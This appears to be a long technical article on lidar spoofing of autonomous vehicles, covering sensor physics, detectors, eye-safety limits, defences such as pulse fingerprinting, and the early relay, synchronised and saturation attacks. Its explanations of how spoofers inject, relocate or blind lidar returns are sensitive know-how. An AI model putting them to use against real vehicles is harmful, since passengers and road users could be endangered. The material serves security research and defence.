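# Lidar spoofing and the testing of autonomous-vehicle perception against sensor physics

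## How lidar measures distance and how software interprets it

Lidar, short for light detection and ranging, measures distance with laser light. A lidar sensor emits a short pulse of infrared light, detects the reflection from whatever the pulse hits, and computes the distance from the delay. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times a second in different directions, and the measurements form a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. Almost all robotaxis carry lidar, and their software uses the map to find cars, people and other objects.

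Lidar spoofing uses an external light source, called a spoofer, to make a lidar record false echoes. In an injection attack, the false echoes make the software report an object that does not exist. In a removal attack, they displace or suppress the points on a real object, so the software misses it. Researchers first demonstrated the weakness in 2015 and have since tested spoofing on many sensors, on moving vehicles and in simulation. The conclusions we can draw from those trials about a car's safety depend a good deal on how each trial produced its false data. Understanding why requires knowing how the system gets from a laser pulse to the box that the software draws around a car.

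### One pulse, one distance

Most automotive lidars time individual pulses. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, follows one such measurement through the hardware. A laser emits a pulse lasting nanoseconds (billionths of a second). The air absorbs and scatters a little of the pulse before it reaches a surface. A matt surface scatters the light in all directions, so only a small part returns towards the lidar, and the share that the receiver's opening can catch falls with the square of the distance. A photodetector turns this light, and any sunlight that arrives with it, into a voltage. A timer records when the voltage crosses a set threshold. Guo's model sets the threshold at five times the usual fluctuation of the background, which keeps false triggers from daylight below about three in ten million comparisons.

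The delay between emission and trigger is the time of flight, *t*. In that time the light has covered the distance *d* to the surface and the same distance back, at the speed of light *c*. So 2*d* = *ct*, and

*d* = *ct*/2.

Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond. If an echo arrives 200 ns after the pulse left, the light has travelled 60 m out and back, so the surface is 30 m away. A timing error of 1 ns changes the calculated path by 30 cm and the measured distance by 15 cm. For one current sensor, Hesai's *XT32M2X 32-Channel Mid-Range Mechanical Lidar User Manual* (2026) gives an accuracy of ±1 cm, which corresponds to an average timing error of about 0.07 ns.

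A real beam is a narrow cone, so a single pulse can hit both the edge of a road sign and the wall behind it. Rife and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Lidar Range-Measurement Ambiguity due to Multiple Returns*, point out that a lidar may then report one surface on one occasion and the other on the next, although many positioning algorithms assume a single surface per beam. For this reason, some sensors output several echoes. The Hesai model can give the first, the strongest and the last, but many others keep only one. In the usual processing, which Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) describe in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks*, the receiver captures the whole rise and fall of the returning light, a signal processor picks out a peak, and the sensor discards the rest to save storage and bandwidth. If a pulse from another source produces the highest peak, the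 sensor calculates the distance from that pulse.

### Why false points stay on the beam

The timer supplies a distance and nothing about direction. Direction comes from the lidar's own mechanics, that is, from which laser fired and which way the scanner was facing when it did. The sensor then places a point at distance *d* along that line. Light from outside can change *d* but has no influence on the line, and so a spoofed point can only slide nearer or further along its beam. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, write this as

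*x*′ = *x* + δ · *x*/‖*x*‖,

where *x* is the point's position measured from the lidar, *x*/‖*x*‖ is an arrow of length one along the beam, and δ is the change in distance, positive or negative.

Suppose a lidar beam points 10° to the left, toward a wall 30 m away. If an attacker's pulse arrives 100 ns after firing, the lidar records a point at 15 m in the same direction. If the lidar keeps only one return per beam, the wall also loses its point. At this level, injection and removal are the same displacement, and they differ only in whether the attacker wants to add a point at 15 m or remove the one at 30 m.

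The receiver accepts the foreign pulse because its threshold trigger responds to any light that is strong enough, and nothing in the light identifies its source. Optical filters block most of the spectrum, but they pass another laser of the same wavelength just as they pass the lidar's own echo. FMCW lidars, which measure distance from the frequency shift of a continuous, frequency-swept beam, are a partial exception. They compare the returning light with the light they are sending, and Guo holds that background light and other devices do not affect them. The review *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* (2020) says only that the technique reduces interference.

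### From echoes to boxes

A lidar has to scan to turn single distances into a scene. The Hesai sensor stacks 32 pairs of lasers and receivers at vertical angles 1.3° apart and spins them on a motor. At ten turns a second, each laser measures every 0.18°, or 2,000 times per turn. The 32 lasers together make 64,000 measurements per turn, or 640,000 a second. Other designs steer the beam with a small moving mirror or light the whole field of view in one flash. One complete sweep is called a frame, and its output is a point cloud, which is a list of 3D points, usually with the brightness of each echo.

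Point clouds are sparser than pictures of them suggest. At 30 m, the Hesai sensor's rows are almost 70 cm apart and its columns about 9 cm apart, so the back of an ordinary car gets two or three rows and perhaps 40 to 60 points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) puts the number at about 2,000 for a much closer car, just ahead of the sensor, in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings used as a research benchmark.

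An object detector is a neural network that takes this list and returns a 3D box, a category and a confidence score for each object. The networks that work well on photographs need a regular grid, but the points in a point cloud are irregularly spaced, and detector designs differ mainly in how they handle this. A voxel-based detector divides space into small cells (voxels), condenses the points in each cell into a few learned numbers, and then runs an image-style network over the grid. PointPillars, a widely used example, uses tall columns as cells because that is faster. Point-based detectors work directly on the individual points. PointRCNN, for example, uses them to propose rough boxes, and a second stage adjusts each box and classifies the object in it. Hybrid detectors combine the voxel-based and point-based approaches, and bird's-eye-view detectors flatten the cloud into an overhead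 map before looking for objects.

None of these designs receives the original echoes, so the network cannot examine the pulse shapes. Yoshida and colleagues argue that false points from a jamming attack are statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the point cloud alone. The network can still reject an arrangement of points that does not resemble a car, but that depends on what it learned in training.

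### What counts as an error, and where it goes

A false positive is a detection with no real object behind it, and a false negative is a real object with no detection. Lidar engineers also call a single wrong point a false positive, but here the terms refer to objects unless otherwise noted. To decide whether a detection matches an object, researchers compare the detected box with the object's actual box using intersection over union (IoU), which is the volume the two boxes share divided by the total volume they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0.

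If a predicted box is exactly the right size for a 4 m long car but sits half a metre too far forward, the predicted and true boxes share 3.5 m of length and together cover 4.5 m, so the IoU is 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. With an offset of one metre, the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. KITTI requires more than 0.7 for cars, so the first box counts as a correct detection, while the second counts as a false positive and the car as a false negative. Spoofing researchers often use looser rules. Sato and colleagues count an injection as successful if a detected box overlaps the intended phantom at all, and they count a removal as successful only if no detected box overlaps the real object. An attack success rate, the share of trials that produce the intended error, therefore means little without the criterion used to measure it.

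The detector's output usually passes through a tracker and a planner before it affects the brakes. The tracker links boxes from frame to frame and estimates how fast each object is moving, and the planner then chooses the car's speed and path. Trackers typically confirm an object only after detecting it in several frames, and they predict a confirmed object's position through a few missed frames, so a false detection or a miss that lasts a single frame often doesn't affect the car's driving. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, the car moves about 1.1 m per frame, so waiting a few frames uses little road, but the car travels 11 m during an error that lasts a full second.

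The planner treats a phantom that persists across frames as an obstacle. Sun and colleagues point to driving-simulator results in which a fake car close ahead made a fast-moving vehicle brake hard, which could injure its passengers. An attacker could also use a fake car to hold a vehicle in place at a traffic light, they write. A planner might instead steer around the phantom into the next lane, but this is an inference from how planners work, as Sun and colleagues' evidence concerns braking. If the software persistently misses a real object, the object's track lapses and nothing prompts the planner to slow down or swerve. Errors of position matter too. At ten frames a second, a box that jumps half a metre between frames implies a speed of 5 m/s, even if the object is standing still. Cameras or radar may contradict the lidar in any of these cases, and the outcome then depends on how the particular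 car combines its sensors.

### Interference between lidars

Even without attackers, lidar makers had reason to worry about pulses from other lidars. In *Dynamic, Decentralized Spatial Code Reuse for OCDMA LiDAR in Robot Swarms*, Alomari (2026) defines mutual interference as one robot's receiver picking up another's pulses and producing spurious distances or corrupting genuine ones. Grollius, in a dissertation on pulsed lidars, found that the probability of this is not negligible. Two of the countermeasures against mutual interference recur in the spoofing literature.

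The first is timing randomisation, in which a lidar varies the interval between its pulses. If a lidar and its neighbour fire at the same steady rate, the neighbour's pulse arrives at the same point in every cycle and produces the same false distance, which can look like a surface. Varying the interval does not affect the lidar's own echoes, because its timer restarts with each firing, but the neighbour's pulses now arrive with a different delay each time. A change of 100 ns in that delay moves the false point by 15 m, so the false surface breaks up into scattered points. Randomisation also hinders a synchronised attack, which depends on predicting when the lidar will fire, but it does not block any light.

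In pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends a coded group of pulses, in the simplest case two with a particular gap between them, and accepts only echoes that show the same code. It therefore rejects a lone pulse from another source. Alomari notes that schemes with fixed codes need as many codes as there are robots, even if few of them are ever within range of one another, and stray pulses may match a simple code by chance. More elaborate codes are constrained by eye-safety limits on the light a lidar may emit. Sato and colleagues stress that makers designed both features to handle accidental interference, not to provide security, and found that the features' resistance to spoofing varies widely from sensor to sensor.

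The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) has drafted a standard test for accidental interference between lidars. Two lidars of the same model stand half a metre apart, first facing each other and then facing the same target. Testers record at least a hundred frames with the second lidar off and again with it on, then count the points that moved by more than a stated distance, for which the draft recommends 0.6 m. The draft explicitly excludes cybersecurity. Passing shows that a lidar tolerates a neighbouring lidar, but not that it would withstand an attacker, who can behave quite differently.

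### Three kinds of test

Researchers can produce false data in three ways to test how spoofing affects a detector, and the work of Sato and colleagues illustrates all three.

A digital perturbation is a change made directly to recorded sensor data, without modeling how the sensor could have produced it. Sato and colleagues describe an earlier study that imitated a spoofer's inaccuracy by adding random noise to the points of a phantom car along the vehicle's forward, left and up directions. This method is easy to run on thousands of scenes, but the leftward and upward noise moves points off their beams, where no false echo could have put them.

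A sensor-model test simulates only changes that are possible under a model of the sensor and the attacker. Sato and colleagues moved the phantom's points only along their beams, with errors whose size came from measurements. They also deleted points at random to represent fingerprinting, and added larger distance errors to represent timing randomisation. With the same detectors and phantom car, attack success rates under the earlier study's noise differed by 70% on average from those under the along-beam errors.

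A hardware test sends light or another physical signal into a real sensor. Sato and colleagues did this with nine lidar models and recorded the resulting point clouds. Such tests are slow and cover only the sensors and conditions that the laboratory tried. They also may not test the software that interprets the point clouds. The ISO procedure, for example, counts displaced points and does not involve a detector.

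Digital, sensor-model and hardware tests each give limited evidence that a perception system is robust. A detector that fails a digital test may have failed on data that no lidar could produce, though one that passes has handled a wider range of changes than physics allows. Sensor-model results hold only as long as the model is accurate, and a better spoofer can make them outdated. A successful hardware attack shows that the attack is possible, but an unsuccessful one may only mean that the experimenters' spoofer was not good enough.

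## Wavelength, absorption and eye-safety limits

A lidar registers a false echo only if the light passes the sensor's optical filter and stands out against the true echo. Both conditions depend on the lidar's wavelength, which makers choose mostly for eye safety and cost. Most automotive lidars work near 905 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre), and a smaller number work near 1550 nm. Both wavelengths are infrared and invisible to people.

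### Two bands and the eye

The eye is transparent at 905 nm, so the cornea and lens focus the light onto a tiny spot on the retina, as they do with visible light. This can raise the light's intensity by a factor of 100,000 or more. Because the light is invisible, a person exposed to it doesn't blink or look away.

Water in the eye absorbs nearly all 1550 nm light before it reaches the retina. The share of light that survives a thickness *x* of water is e^(−α*x*), where α is the absorption coefficient. Standard optical tables put α at roughly 0.07 per centimetre at 905 nm and 10 per centimetre at 1550 nm. An adult eye is about 2.4 cm long, so if we treat it as water, around 85% of the 905 nm light reaches the back and less than a billionth of the 1550 nm light does. According to *Terabit Indoor Laser-Based Wireless Communications* (2022), the main danger is to the retina below about 1400 nm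 and to the cornea and skin above it. The cornea and skin tolerate more light because nothing has focused the beam before it reaches them.

### What Class 1 allows

IEC 60825-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's international standard for laser products, sorts products into classes by hazard. Car lidars are normally Class 1, meaning they are safe in all normal use. Each class has an accessible emission limit, the most laser energy or power to which the product may expose people, based on what the eye can tolerate. *Design and Optimisation of High-Speed Receivers for 6G Optical Wireless Networks* (2022) explains that the power entering the pupil must stay below the permitted exposure multiplied by the pupil's area, even with the eye in the most hazardous position.

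For a point-like source at 905 nm, the 2014 edition of the standard sets these Class 1 limits:

single pulse, from 0.01 ns to 5 µs: 7.7 × 10⁻⁸ × *C*₄ joules

average power over a long exposure: 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ × *C*₄ watts

*C*₄ is a correction for the eye's falling sensitivity as the wavelength λ (in nm) increases:

*C*₄ = 10^(0.002(λ − 700))

At 905 nm the exponent is 0.41, so *C*₄ is 2.57. At 1550 nm the limits are fixed at 8 × 10⁻³ joules for a nanosecond pulse and 10⁻² watts for average power.

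| Class 1 limit | 905 nm | 1550 nm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nanosecond-scale pulse | 198 nJ | 8 mJ | about 40,000 |
| Average power, long exposure | 1.0 mW | 10 mW | about 10 |

Published calculations agree with the average-power row. *Efficient and Privacy-Protecting Background Removal for 2D Video Streaming* (2025) gives a limit slightly above 1 mW for the 940 nm lidar in a phone, where the formula gives 1.2 mW. *Keyhole Imaging* (2019), a paper on seeing around corners with lasers, gives 9.9 mW for 1550 nm.

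Quoting only one of the two ratios is misleading because they differ so much. A product has to meet both the single-pulse and average-power limits, so the stricter one governs. If a fixed beam sends 100,000 pulses a second into one pupil, the average-power limit allows 10 nJ per pulse at 905 nm and 100 nJ at 1550 nm. Both figures are well under the single-pulse limits, so the longer wavelength allows ten times as much energy per pulse in this case, and 40,000 times as much only for an isolated pulse.

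Real lidars fall in between because they scan. Velodyne, which made many of the early spinning sensors, told the trade magazine Laser Focus World that its 2 mW beams cross a person's eye in about a millisecond. Each crossing delivers roughly 2 µJ. For exposures of this length, the standard allows 7 × 10⁻⁴ × *t*^0.75 × *C*₄ joules, with *t* in seconds, which comes to about 10 µJ. So a 2 mW beam can be Class 1 if it keeps moving, even though the long-exposure limit is 1 mW. Luminar, the best-known maker of 1550 nm lidars, used to claim a 40-fold power advantage.

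The limits have also changed between editions of the safety standard. *Proposal and demonstration of germanium-on-silicon lock-in pixels* (2018) compared the peak power allowed at 940 nm and 1350 nm. The limit at 1350 nm was about ten times higher under the 2007 edition and about ten thousand times higher under the 2014 edition. Claims about the advantage of longer wavelengths are hard to interpret without knowing which edition they refer to.

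### Damage claims at 1550 nm

Lidar at 1550 nm, often described as "eye-safe", is safe only up to a certain power, above which the beam can burn the surface of the cornea. Laser Focus World reported a claim that this had happened to one person, with a laser that had been assessed as safe at the point where the beam leaves the device. The details stayed private. Bruce Stuck (spelled "Struck" in the magazine), a specialist in the effects of light on the body, thought the injury was possible but would have required an unusual viewing situation, and he called for thorough measurements. One undocumented case is weak evidence that these lidars injure people, but it is fair to criticize the lack of published measurements.

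According to Luminar's Matthew Weed, every 1550 nm car lidar the company knew of amplified its light in an optical fibre powered by other lasers with wavelengths below 1000 nm. If some of that shorter-wavelength light leaks out, it can reach the retina. Good filtering prevents this, but the US standards institute NIST had earlier found that cheap green laser pointers often leaked infrared in the same way.

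The camera dispute began at the 2019 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, where an engineer, Jit Ray Chowdhury, photographed a car fitted with a 1550 nm lidar from AEye and afterwards found coloured spots on his pictures. AEye said it had seen no such problem when photographing its lidars. Chowdhury discarded the camera before the company could examine it, so nobody established the cause.

This kind of damage is physically plausible because a camera lacks the water that protects a retina. Its glass lens transmits 1550 nm light and focuses it onto the chip. Silicon should not respond to light of this wavelength, but Luminar found that silicon sensors sometimes responded to its lidar. Weed's possible explanations were heating and two-photon absorption, in which two photons arriving together supply the energy that one alone could not. Self-driving cars also carry cameras, and an oncoming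 car's lidar may shine straight into them.

### Detectors, weather and the industry's choice

Lidars used 905 nm before 1550 nm mainly because silicon can detect it. A detector material responds only if a single photon carries enough energy to free an electron in it, which for silicon is about 1.12 electronvolts (eV). A photon's energy in eV is 1240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, giving 1.37 eV at 905 nm and 0.80 eV at 1550 nm. Silicon therefore stops responding at about 1100 nm. Lidars at 1550 nm generally use indium gallium arsenide, which costs more. Suitable 905 nm lasers were also cheap and small when the first spinning lidars appeared. *Lidar for Autonomous Driving* lists eye safety, cost and the transparency of the air as the main considerations in choosing a wavelength, and on those grounds 905 nm was still the mainstream choice in 2020.

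Water in the environment also favours 905 nm, though by less than the absorption figures suggest. Velodyne, which had a commercial interest because it sold 905 nm sensors, argued that a 1550 nm lidar may need more power for the same range because atmospheric moisture scatters more of its light. The argument doesn't hold well for fog. Fog droplets are usually at least several thousand nanometres across, larger than either wavelength, so they scatter both about equally.

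Fog weakens lidar signals in both bands. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its initial strength. If visibility is 100 m, a pulse travels that distance to an object 50 m away and back, so the echo arrives with about 5% of the strength it would have had in clear air.

*Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving*, by Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, models rain with a formula in which the echo shrinks by a further factor of e^(−2α*z*) over a distance *z*. The 2 is there because the light crosses the rain twice. α covers scattering as well as absorption, and grows with the rain rate *R*, in millimetres per hour, as 0.01 × *R*^0.6, so α nearly triples when the rain rate rises from 5 to 30 mm per hour. The constants come from 905 nm sensors and can't simply be applied at 1550 nm.

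Wet surfaces can degrade lidar performance more than the rain in the air. Capraru and colleagues cite field measurements by Hahner and others in which a layer of water 0.53 mm thick halved the maximum range of a Velodyne VLP-16, a 905 nm sensor. They also report that in heavy rain the number of points from the road surface fell by more than 90% beyond 12 m. The water film reflects the light forward, away from the lidar. Absorption can't explain these losses, since half a millimetre of water absorbs less than 1% of 905 nm light. At 1550 nm, according to optical tables, the same film would also absorb about 40% of the light on each pass, so a wet road or sensor window should weaken the signal of a 1550 nm lidar more.

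The argument for 1550 nm lidar has always been its longer range. Laser Focus World wrote that eye-safety rules limited many 905 nm car lidars to around 100 m, which is enough for a robotaxi in a city but too little for a motorway. That argument has weakened. Sato and colleagues' study of nine lidars lists two 905 nm models with specified ranges of 260 m and 300 m.

In 2026 the industry is mostly choosing 905 nm. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) compares its new lidar chip with five earlier designs, and all six use 905 nm. Volvo dropped the lidar made by Luminar, the main commercial backer of 1550 nm, as standard equipment in November 2025. Luminar filed for bankruptcy the next month, and MicroVision bought its remaining assets for $33 million in February 2026. Wavelength may not explain the failure,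 since losing its best-known carmaker customer would have hurt Luminar at any wavelength. FMCW lidars are a separate market, and developers commonly build those around 1550 nm.

### How faint a true echo is

The safety limit matters so much because very little of the light comes back. Rezaei, Hussein and Moazeni (2022), in *Secure FMCW LiDAR Systems with Frequency Encryption*, use a standard form of the lidar range equation:

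*P*ᵣ/*P*ₜ = η*A*/(π*d*²)

*P*ₜ is the power the lidar sends out and *P*ᵣ is the power it receives. *A* is the area of the receiver's opening, *d* is the distance to the object, and η is the share of light the object reflects. The equation holds for an object with a matt surface that fills the beam, assuming no losses in the air.

Take a receiver with an opening of 1 cm² and a dark object, reflecting 10%, at 60 m. The ratio is

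(0.1 × 0.0001)/(π × 60²) ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than a billionth. Engineers would call this a loss of 90.5 decibels. If the lidar sends out a 905 nm pulse of 50 nJ, about 230 billion photons leave the sensor and about 200 return. From 120 m away, only about 50 return.

Most of this loss comes from scattering at the object, so light that travels directly from another source to the lidar avoids it. The receiver must be sensitive enough to detect a few hundred photons or fewer, so it is vulnerable to any direct light that gets through its filter.

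### Whom the limit binds

The eye-safety limit does not physically restrict what an attacker can emit. This limit, the accessible emission limit, applies to laser products. Manufacturers must classify their lasers, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration can act against those who sell non-compliant ones. A spoofer is not a product on the market, and its operator is already doing something dangerous and probably illegal, so the safety rule is unlikely to deter them.

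Researchers observe the limits for ethical reasons, and protect people where their experiments might exceed them. In the nine-lidar study, Sato and colleagues worked in a controlled environment and wore safety goggles. For the 2025 road trials reported in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues had exclusive use of a private road and gave goggles to anyone the laser might reach. An attacker indifferent to bystanders wouldn't take these precautions, so real attacks could be stronger than published ones.

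In simulated tests, a sensor model can reasonably limit outside light to Class 1 levels when the source is a neighbouring car's lidar, but not when it is an attacker.

The exposure limit mainly restricts defenders. *Hybrid Human-Machine Perception via Adaptive LiDAR for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2025) describes the ordinary form of the problem, in which the limit caps the power a lidar may emit and therefore its range. Any defence that needs extra light has to take it from the same allowance.

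### What coded pulses cost in range

Pulse fingerprinting defends against spoofing by sending coded groups of pulses. The codes in current products are simple, and adding pulses is the obvious way to make them harder for an attacker to match. Sato and colleagues estimate that if the lidar divides a fixed power budget equally among *N* pulses, each pulse has 1/*N* of the power and the range falls to about 1/√*N* of what it was.

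The square root comes from the range equation. Let *P*ₘᵢₙ be the weakest echo that the receiver can detect. Solving for the distance at which the echo is that weak gives

*d*ₘₐₓ = √(η*AP*ₜ/(π*P*ₘᵢₙ)).

Dividing *P*ₜ by *N* divides *d*ₘₐₓ by √*N*. A lidar that detects an object up to 200 m away with one pulse would detect it up to about 141 m away with two pulses, 100 m with four and 67 m with nine. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) covers 200 m in 6.7 seconds and 100 m in 3.3 seconds, so a four-pulse code would halve the time available to react.

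This estimate could be off in either direction. It assumes that the receiver must detect each pulse separately and that the sensor already uses its whole safety allowance. A receiver that added echoes together before applying its threshold would lose less range, though it might also be easier to fool. In rain or fog, the signal weakens faster with distance than the equation assumes, so the lidar's already shorter range would shrink by a smaller proportion.

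Sato and colleagues suggest two solutions: codes that achieve more complexity with fewer pulses, and a move to 1550 nm. Under the average-power limits above, a 1550 nm lidar could send ten times as many pulses of the same energy as a 905 nm lidar. This is a security argument for the longer wavelength, but the industry is mostly moving away from it.

Nonaka and colleagues took the first route. Their chip is designed to send only two pulses per measurement, but to vary both the gap between them and their relative strength at random. It would accept a pair of echoes only if

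|Δ*t*′ − Δ*t*| ≤ τ and |*r*′ − *r*| ≤ ε,

where Δ*t* and *r* are the gap and strength ratio it sent, Δ*t*′ and *r*′ are the ones it received, and τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip. In an indoor test with a person standing 40 m away, 73% of the measurements under attack came out right with this check and none did without it.

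The team scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check afterwards on a computer, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. They tried only one type of attack, and 27% of the measurements were still lost. The prototype detected bright targets at up to 120 m and dark ones at up to 50 m. The team attributes these limits to losses in its optics. The check may shorten the range further, because the receiver needs both pulses to measure the ratio. The chip can turn a pulse down to a tenth of full strength, and by the range equation a pulse that weak carries only about a third as far.

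### Matching the sensor's band

A spoofer has to use light that the target sensor lets in. In their work on jamming, Yoshida and colleagues assume that the attacker's laser has the same wavelength as the lidar. In practice, how close the match must be depends on whether the sensor has a band-pass filter, which admits only a limited range of wavelengths, and on how narrow that range is.

The nine-lidar study contains an accidental test of this. Seven of the sensors and the researchers' spoofer used 905 nm. The Ouster OS1-32 used 865 nm, and the team could inject only 28 points into it. Sato and colleagues attribute this to their lack of a suitable 865 nm laser, not to the sensor's security features. They say an unusual wavelength may give a kind of immunity in practice, but expect it to fade if more lidars adopt the wavelength and matching lasers become common. The low count therefore gives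 very little evidence of how the OS1-32 would respond to light in its own band.

An unusual wavelength does not protect a lidar from spoofing unless the sensor filters out other wavelengths. Intel's L515 used 860 nm, only 5 nm from the Ouster sensor's wavelength, but the 905 nm spoofer affected it directly because the L515 had no band-pass filter.

None of the nine sensors worked at 1550 nm. Sato and colleagues attribute this to cost and supply, and say that 1550 nm lidars may respond differently. Later hardware experiments have used the same band as the nine sensors. The 2025 road trials included the Velodyne VLP-32c and Hesai's AT128, both 905 nm sensors. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a study of attacks on the software that works out a robot's position, again used the VLP-16. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published spoofing test on a real 1550 nm lidar, though nothing in the physics of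 timing a pulse suggests that such a sensor would be immune.

### FMCW lidars

FMCW lidars change the problem more than a new wavelength does, because they respond to the frequency of the light as well as its strength. The frequency of the beam climbs at a steady rate γ. By the time an echo returns after a delay τ, the outgoing light has moved on to a higher frequency. The sensor mixes the two, and the detector's current oscillates at the difference between them, the beat frequency:

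*f* = γτ

In Rezaei and colleagues' model, the frequency rises by 100 MHz every microsecond. An echo from 60 m returns after 0.4 µs, so the beat frequency is 40 MHz.

Ordinary outside light doesn't produce a beat like this. Even two lasers from the same batch can differ in frequency by tens of gigahertz, far outside the range the receiver measures. A scanning FMCW lidar also points at any one spot only briefly in each frame. For both reasons, engineers had considered these sensors hard to interfere with deliberately.

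Rezaei and colleagues questioned this in what they describe as the first study of spoofing against scanning FMCW lidars. They had no commercial sensor to test, so they simulated one with realistic component values. They concluded that if the lidar repeats the same sweep in every frame, an attacker could in principle learn to imitate it. In the simulation, the false signal made an object at 60 m appear at 90 m. They calculated that the placement was precise only to about 27 m, which is too coarse to draw the shape of a car.

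A simulation can show that a design isn't inherently immune to spoofing, but not how hard the attack would be against a real sensor on a moving car. In 2026, Nonaka and colleagues still credited FMCW lidar with some inherent robustness, and named its high cost as the obstacle to wider use. Guo's claim that background light and other devices do not affect these lidars is compatible with the simulation, which modeled deliberate imitation rather than unrelated light.

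As a defence, Rezaei and colleagues propose changing the sweep rate at random from frame to frame, so that what an attacker learns in one frame is out of date in the next. When the rate changed by 20% in their simulation, the false signal spread across many frequencies and no longer formed a distinct peak. It still added noise, which made the measurement of the true distance less precise. Even with changes of 60%, the lidar had to sweep a frequency band 3.2 times as wide to recover its original precision.

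## The first relayed and injected echoes, 2015 to 2017

The first spoofing experiments targeted pulsed lidars that fired at regular intervals and sent the same plain pulse every time. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, presented by Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2015, described attacks on a driver-assistance camera and one lidar, the ibeo LUX 3. The lidar scanned a 110° field in four stacked layers, had a range of up to 200 m and could report up to three echoes per pulse. The team used no knowledge of its internal signals.

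### False walls in the laboratory

The lidar, a LUX 3, stood indoors, facing a wall one metre away. In the first test, a relay attack, the team picked up its pulses and sent them back, which produced echoes at 20 m and 50 m, where there was nothing. In the second test, each pulse from the lidar triggered a reply after an adjustable delay. This created a copy of the wall at about 50 m, which the team moved nearer or further by changing the delay. Sending several replies per pulse produced copies at 40, 50 and 70 m. The lidar reported the copies as second and third echoes, so they did not replace the real wall in the output.

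The tracking software supplied with the LUX 3 classified the false walls as "Unknown big" and sometimes as "Car". It tracked them poorly, taking one false wall for three different new objects in less than half a second. The paper's conclusion says that the lidar successfully tracked the fake objects, which is more than this result supports. A planner that waits for a stable track might have ignored such a wall, but a car's own software could have tracked it better than ibeo's did.

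The tracker could follow at most 65 objects, and Petit and colleagues suggested that an attacker could fill it with false objects so that it could not track real ones. Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, had seen Petit present the work that July. He replied in *Tricking LIDARS and robocars* that most developers did not use the manufacturer's software, and that any tracker should at least report when it is full.

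Petit and colleagues acknowledged that they had worked only indoors, had not tested the range of the lidar attacks, and had no access to a complete vehicle, so they could not say how one would react. They expected similar results outdoors but said the main difficulty would be synchronising with a passing car's lidar. In *Practical cyber-attacks on autonomous vehicles*, a thesis on the same sensors, Stottelaar (2015) also calls the experiments proofs of concept.

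The experiments included no car, and nobody had measured the attack's range, but press reports implied otherwise. Physics Today's *Self-driving cars could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015), summarising a BBC report, said that the illusion had caused a car to slow down or stop. TechSpot gave the attack a range of up to 330 feet (100 m).

### Why a relay cannot bring an object closer

All the false walls were further away than the real one, and Petit and colleagues listed this as a limitation. Part of the reason lies in the time-of-flight formula. Suppose a relay stands at distance *s* from the lidar and waits for a time *w* before sending the pulse back. The light takes *s*/*c* to reach the relay and *s*/*c* to return, so the lidar measures a delay of

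*t* = 2*s*/*c* + *w*

and calculates a distance of

*d* = *ct*/2 = *s* + *cw*/2.

The wait can't be less than zero, so *d* can't be less than *s*. A relay 12 m away that waits 100 ns produces a point at 27 m. A perfect relay with no wait would produce a point at 12 m, its own position. Putting the receiving and transmitting halves in different places doesn't remove this limit, because the signal still has to travel between them and can't go faster than light.

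The spoofing equipment adds its own delay, which Petit and colleagues found to be 64 ns. They said this corresponded to the 20 m at which their nearest false echo appeared. But light covers about 19 m in 64 ns, and the lidar halves the path to get the distance. The delay therefore accounts for only 9.6 m of the 20 m, and they don't explain the rest.

The false object also has to lie in the relay's direction, behind the device. The lidar accepts light only from a narrow cone around the direction it is facing, so it normally registers the relay's light only when it faces the relay.

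A relay attack is fairly weak on a road because the phantom appears farther away than the attacker. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) observed in *Illusion and Dazzle* that the attacker, being nearer to the victim, would be the more pressing obstacle. Petit and colleagues had argued in 2015 that distant objects can still matter, because a car plans its route around them and at high speed covers 40 m in about a second.

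### Points nearer than the spoofer

Shin and colleagues at KAIST, a Korean university, overcame the distance limit on a different sensor, the Velodyne VLP-16. A relay 12 m from the lidar cannot make a point appear at 6 m, because it would have to send its light 40 ns before the lidar's pulse reached it. But the VLP-16 fired at a steady rate, so a spoofer could use earlier pulses to predict the next one and send its light ahead of time. The lidar calculates distance from the time between its latest firing and the arrival of light it accepts, and it cannot check whether that light left the spoofer before or after the pulse arrived there.

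This synchronised attack also requires the attacker to know the pulse's form in advance. Shin and colleagues searched published specifications and found no automotive lidar that randomly changes its pulse form. In their test, the spoofer was 12 m from the VLP-16, and false points appeared between the two.

Shin and colleagues never got more than ten fake points on the VLP-16. Its receiver accepted the spoofer's light over only about 2° of each turn, and their equipment could affect only every second measurement in that span. The 2015 experiment on the LUX 3 had produced at least 200 points, by Sato and colleagues' later count, spread over roughly 30°. Shin and colleagues attributed the difference to the LUX 3's wider receiving angle. The VLP-16 also reported at most two echoes per direction, so it could not have shown the row of three fake walls behind a real one. Tests of just two lidars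 thus showed that much of what a spoofer could do depended on the sensor.

### Blinding the receiver

The Korean team's other method, the saturation attack, needs no timing. A photodetector's output rises with the strength of the incoming light only up to a point, then levels off. If a strong continuous source holds the receiver at that level, a true echo no longer makes the signal cross the detection threshold, and the timer records nothing.

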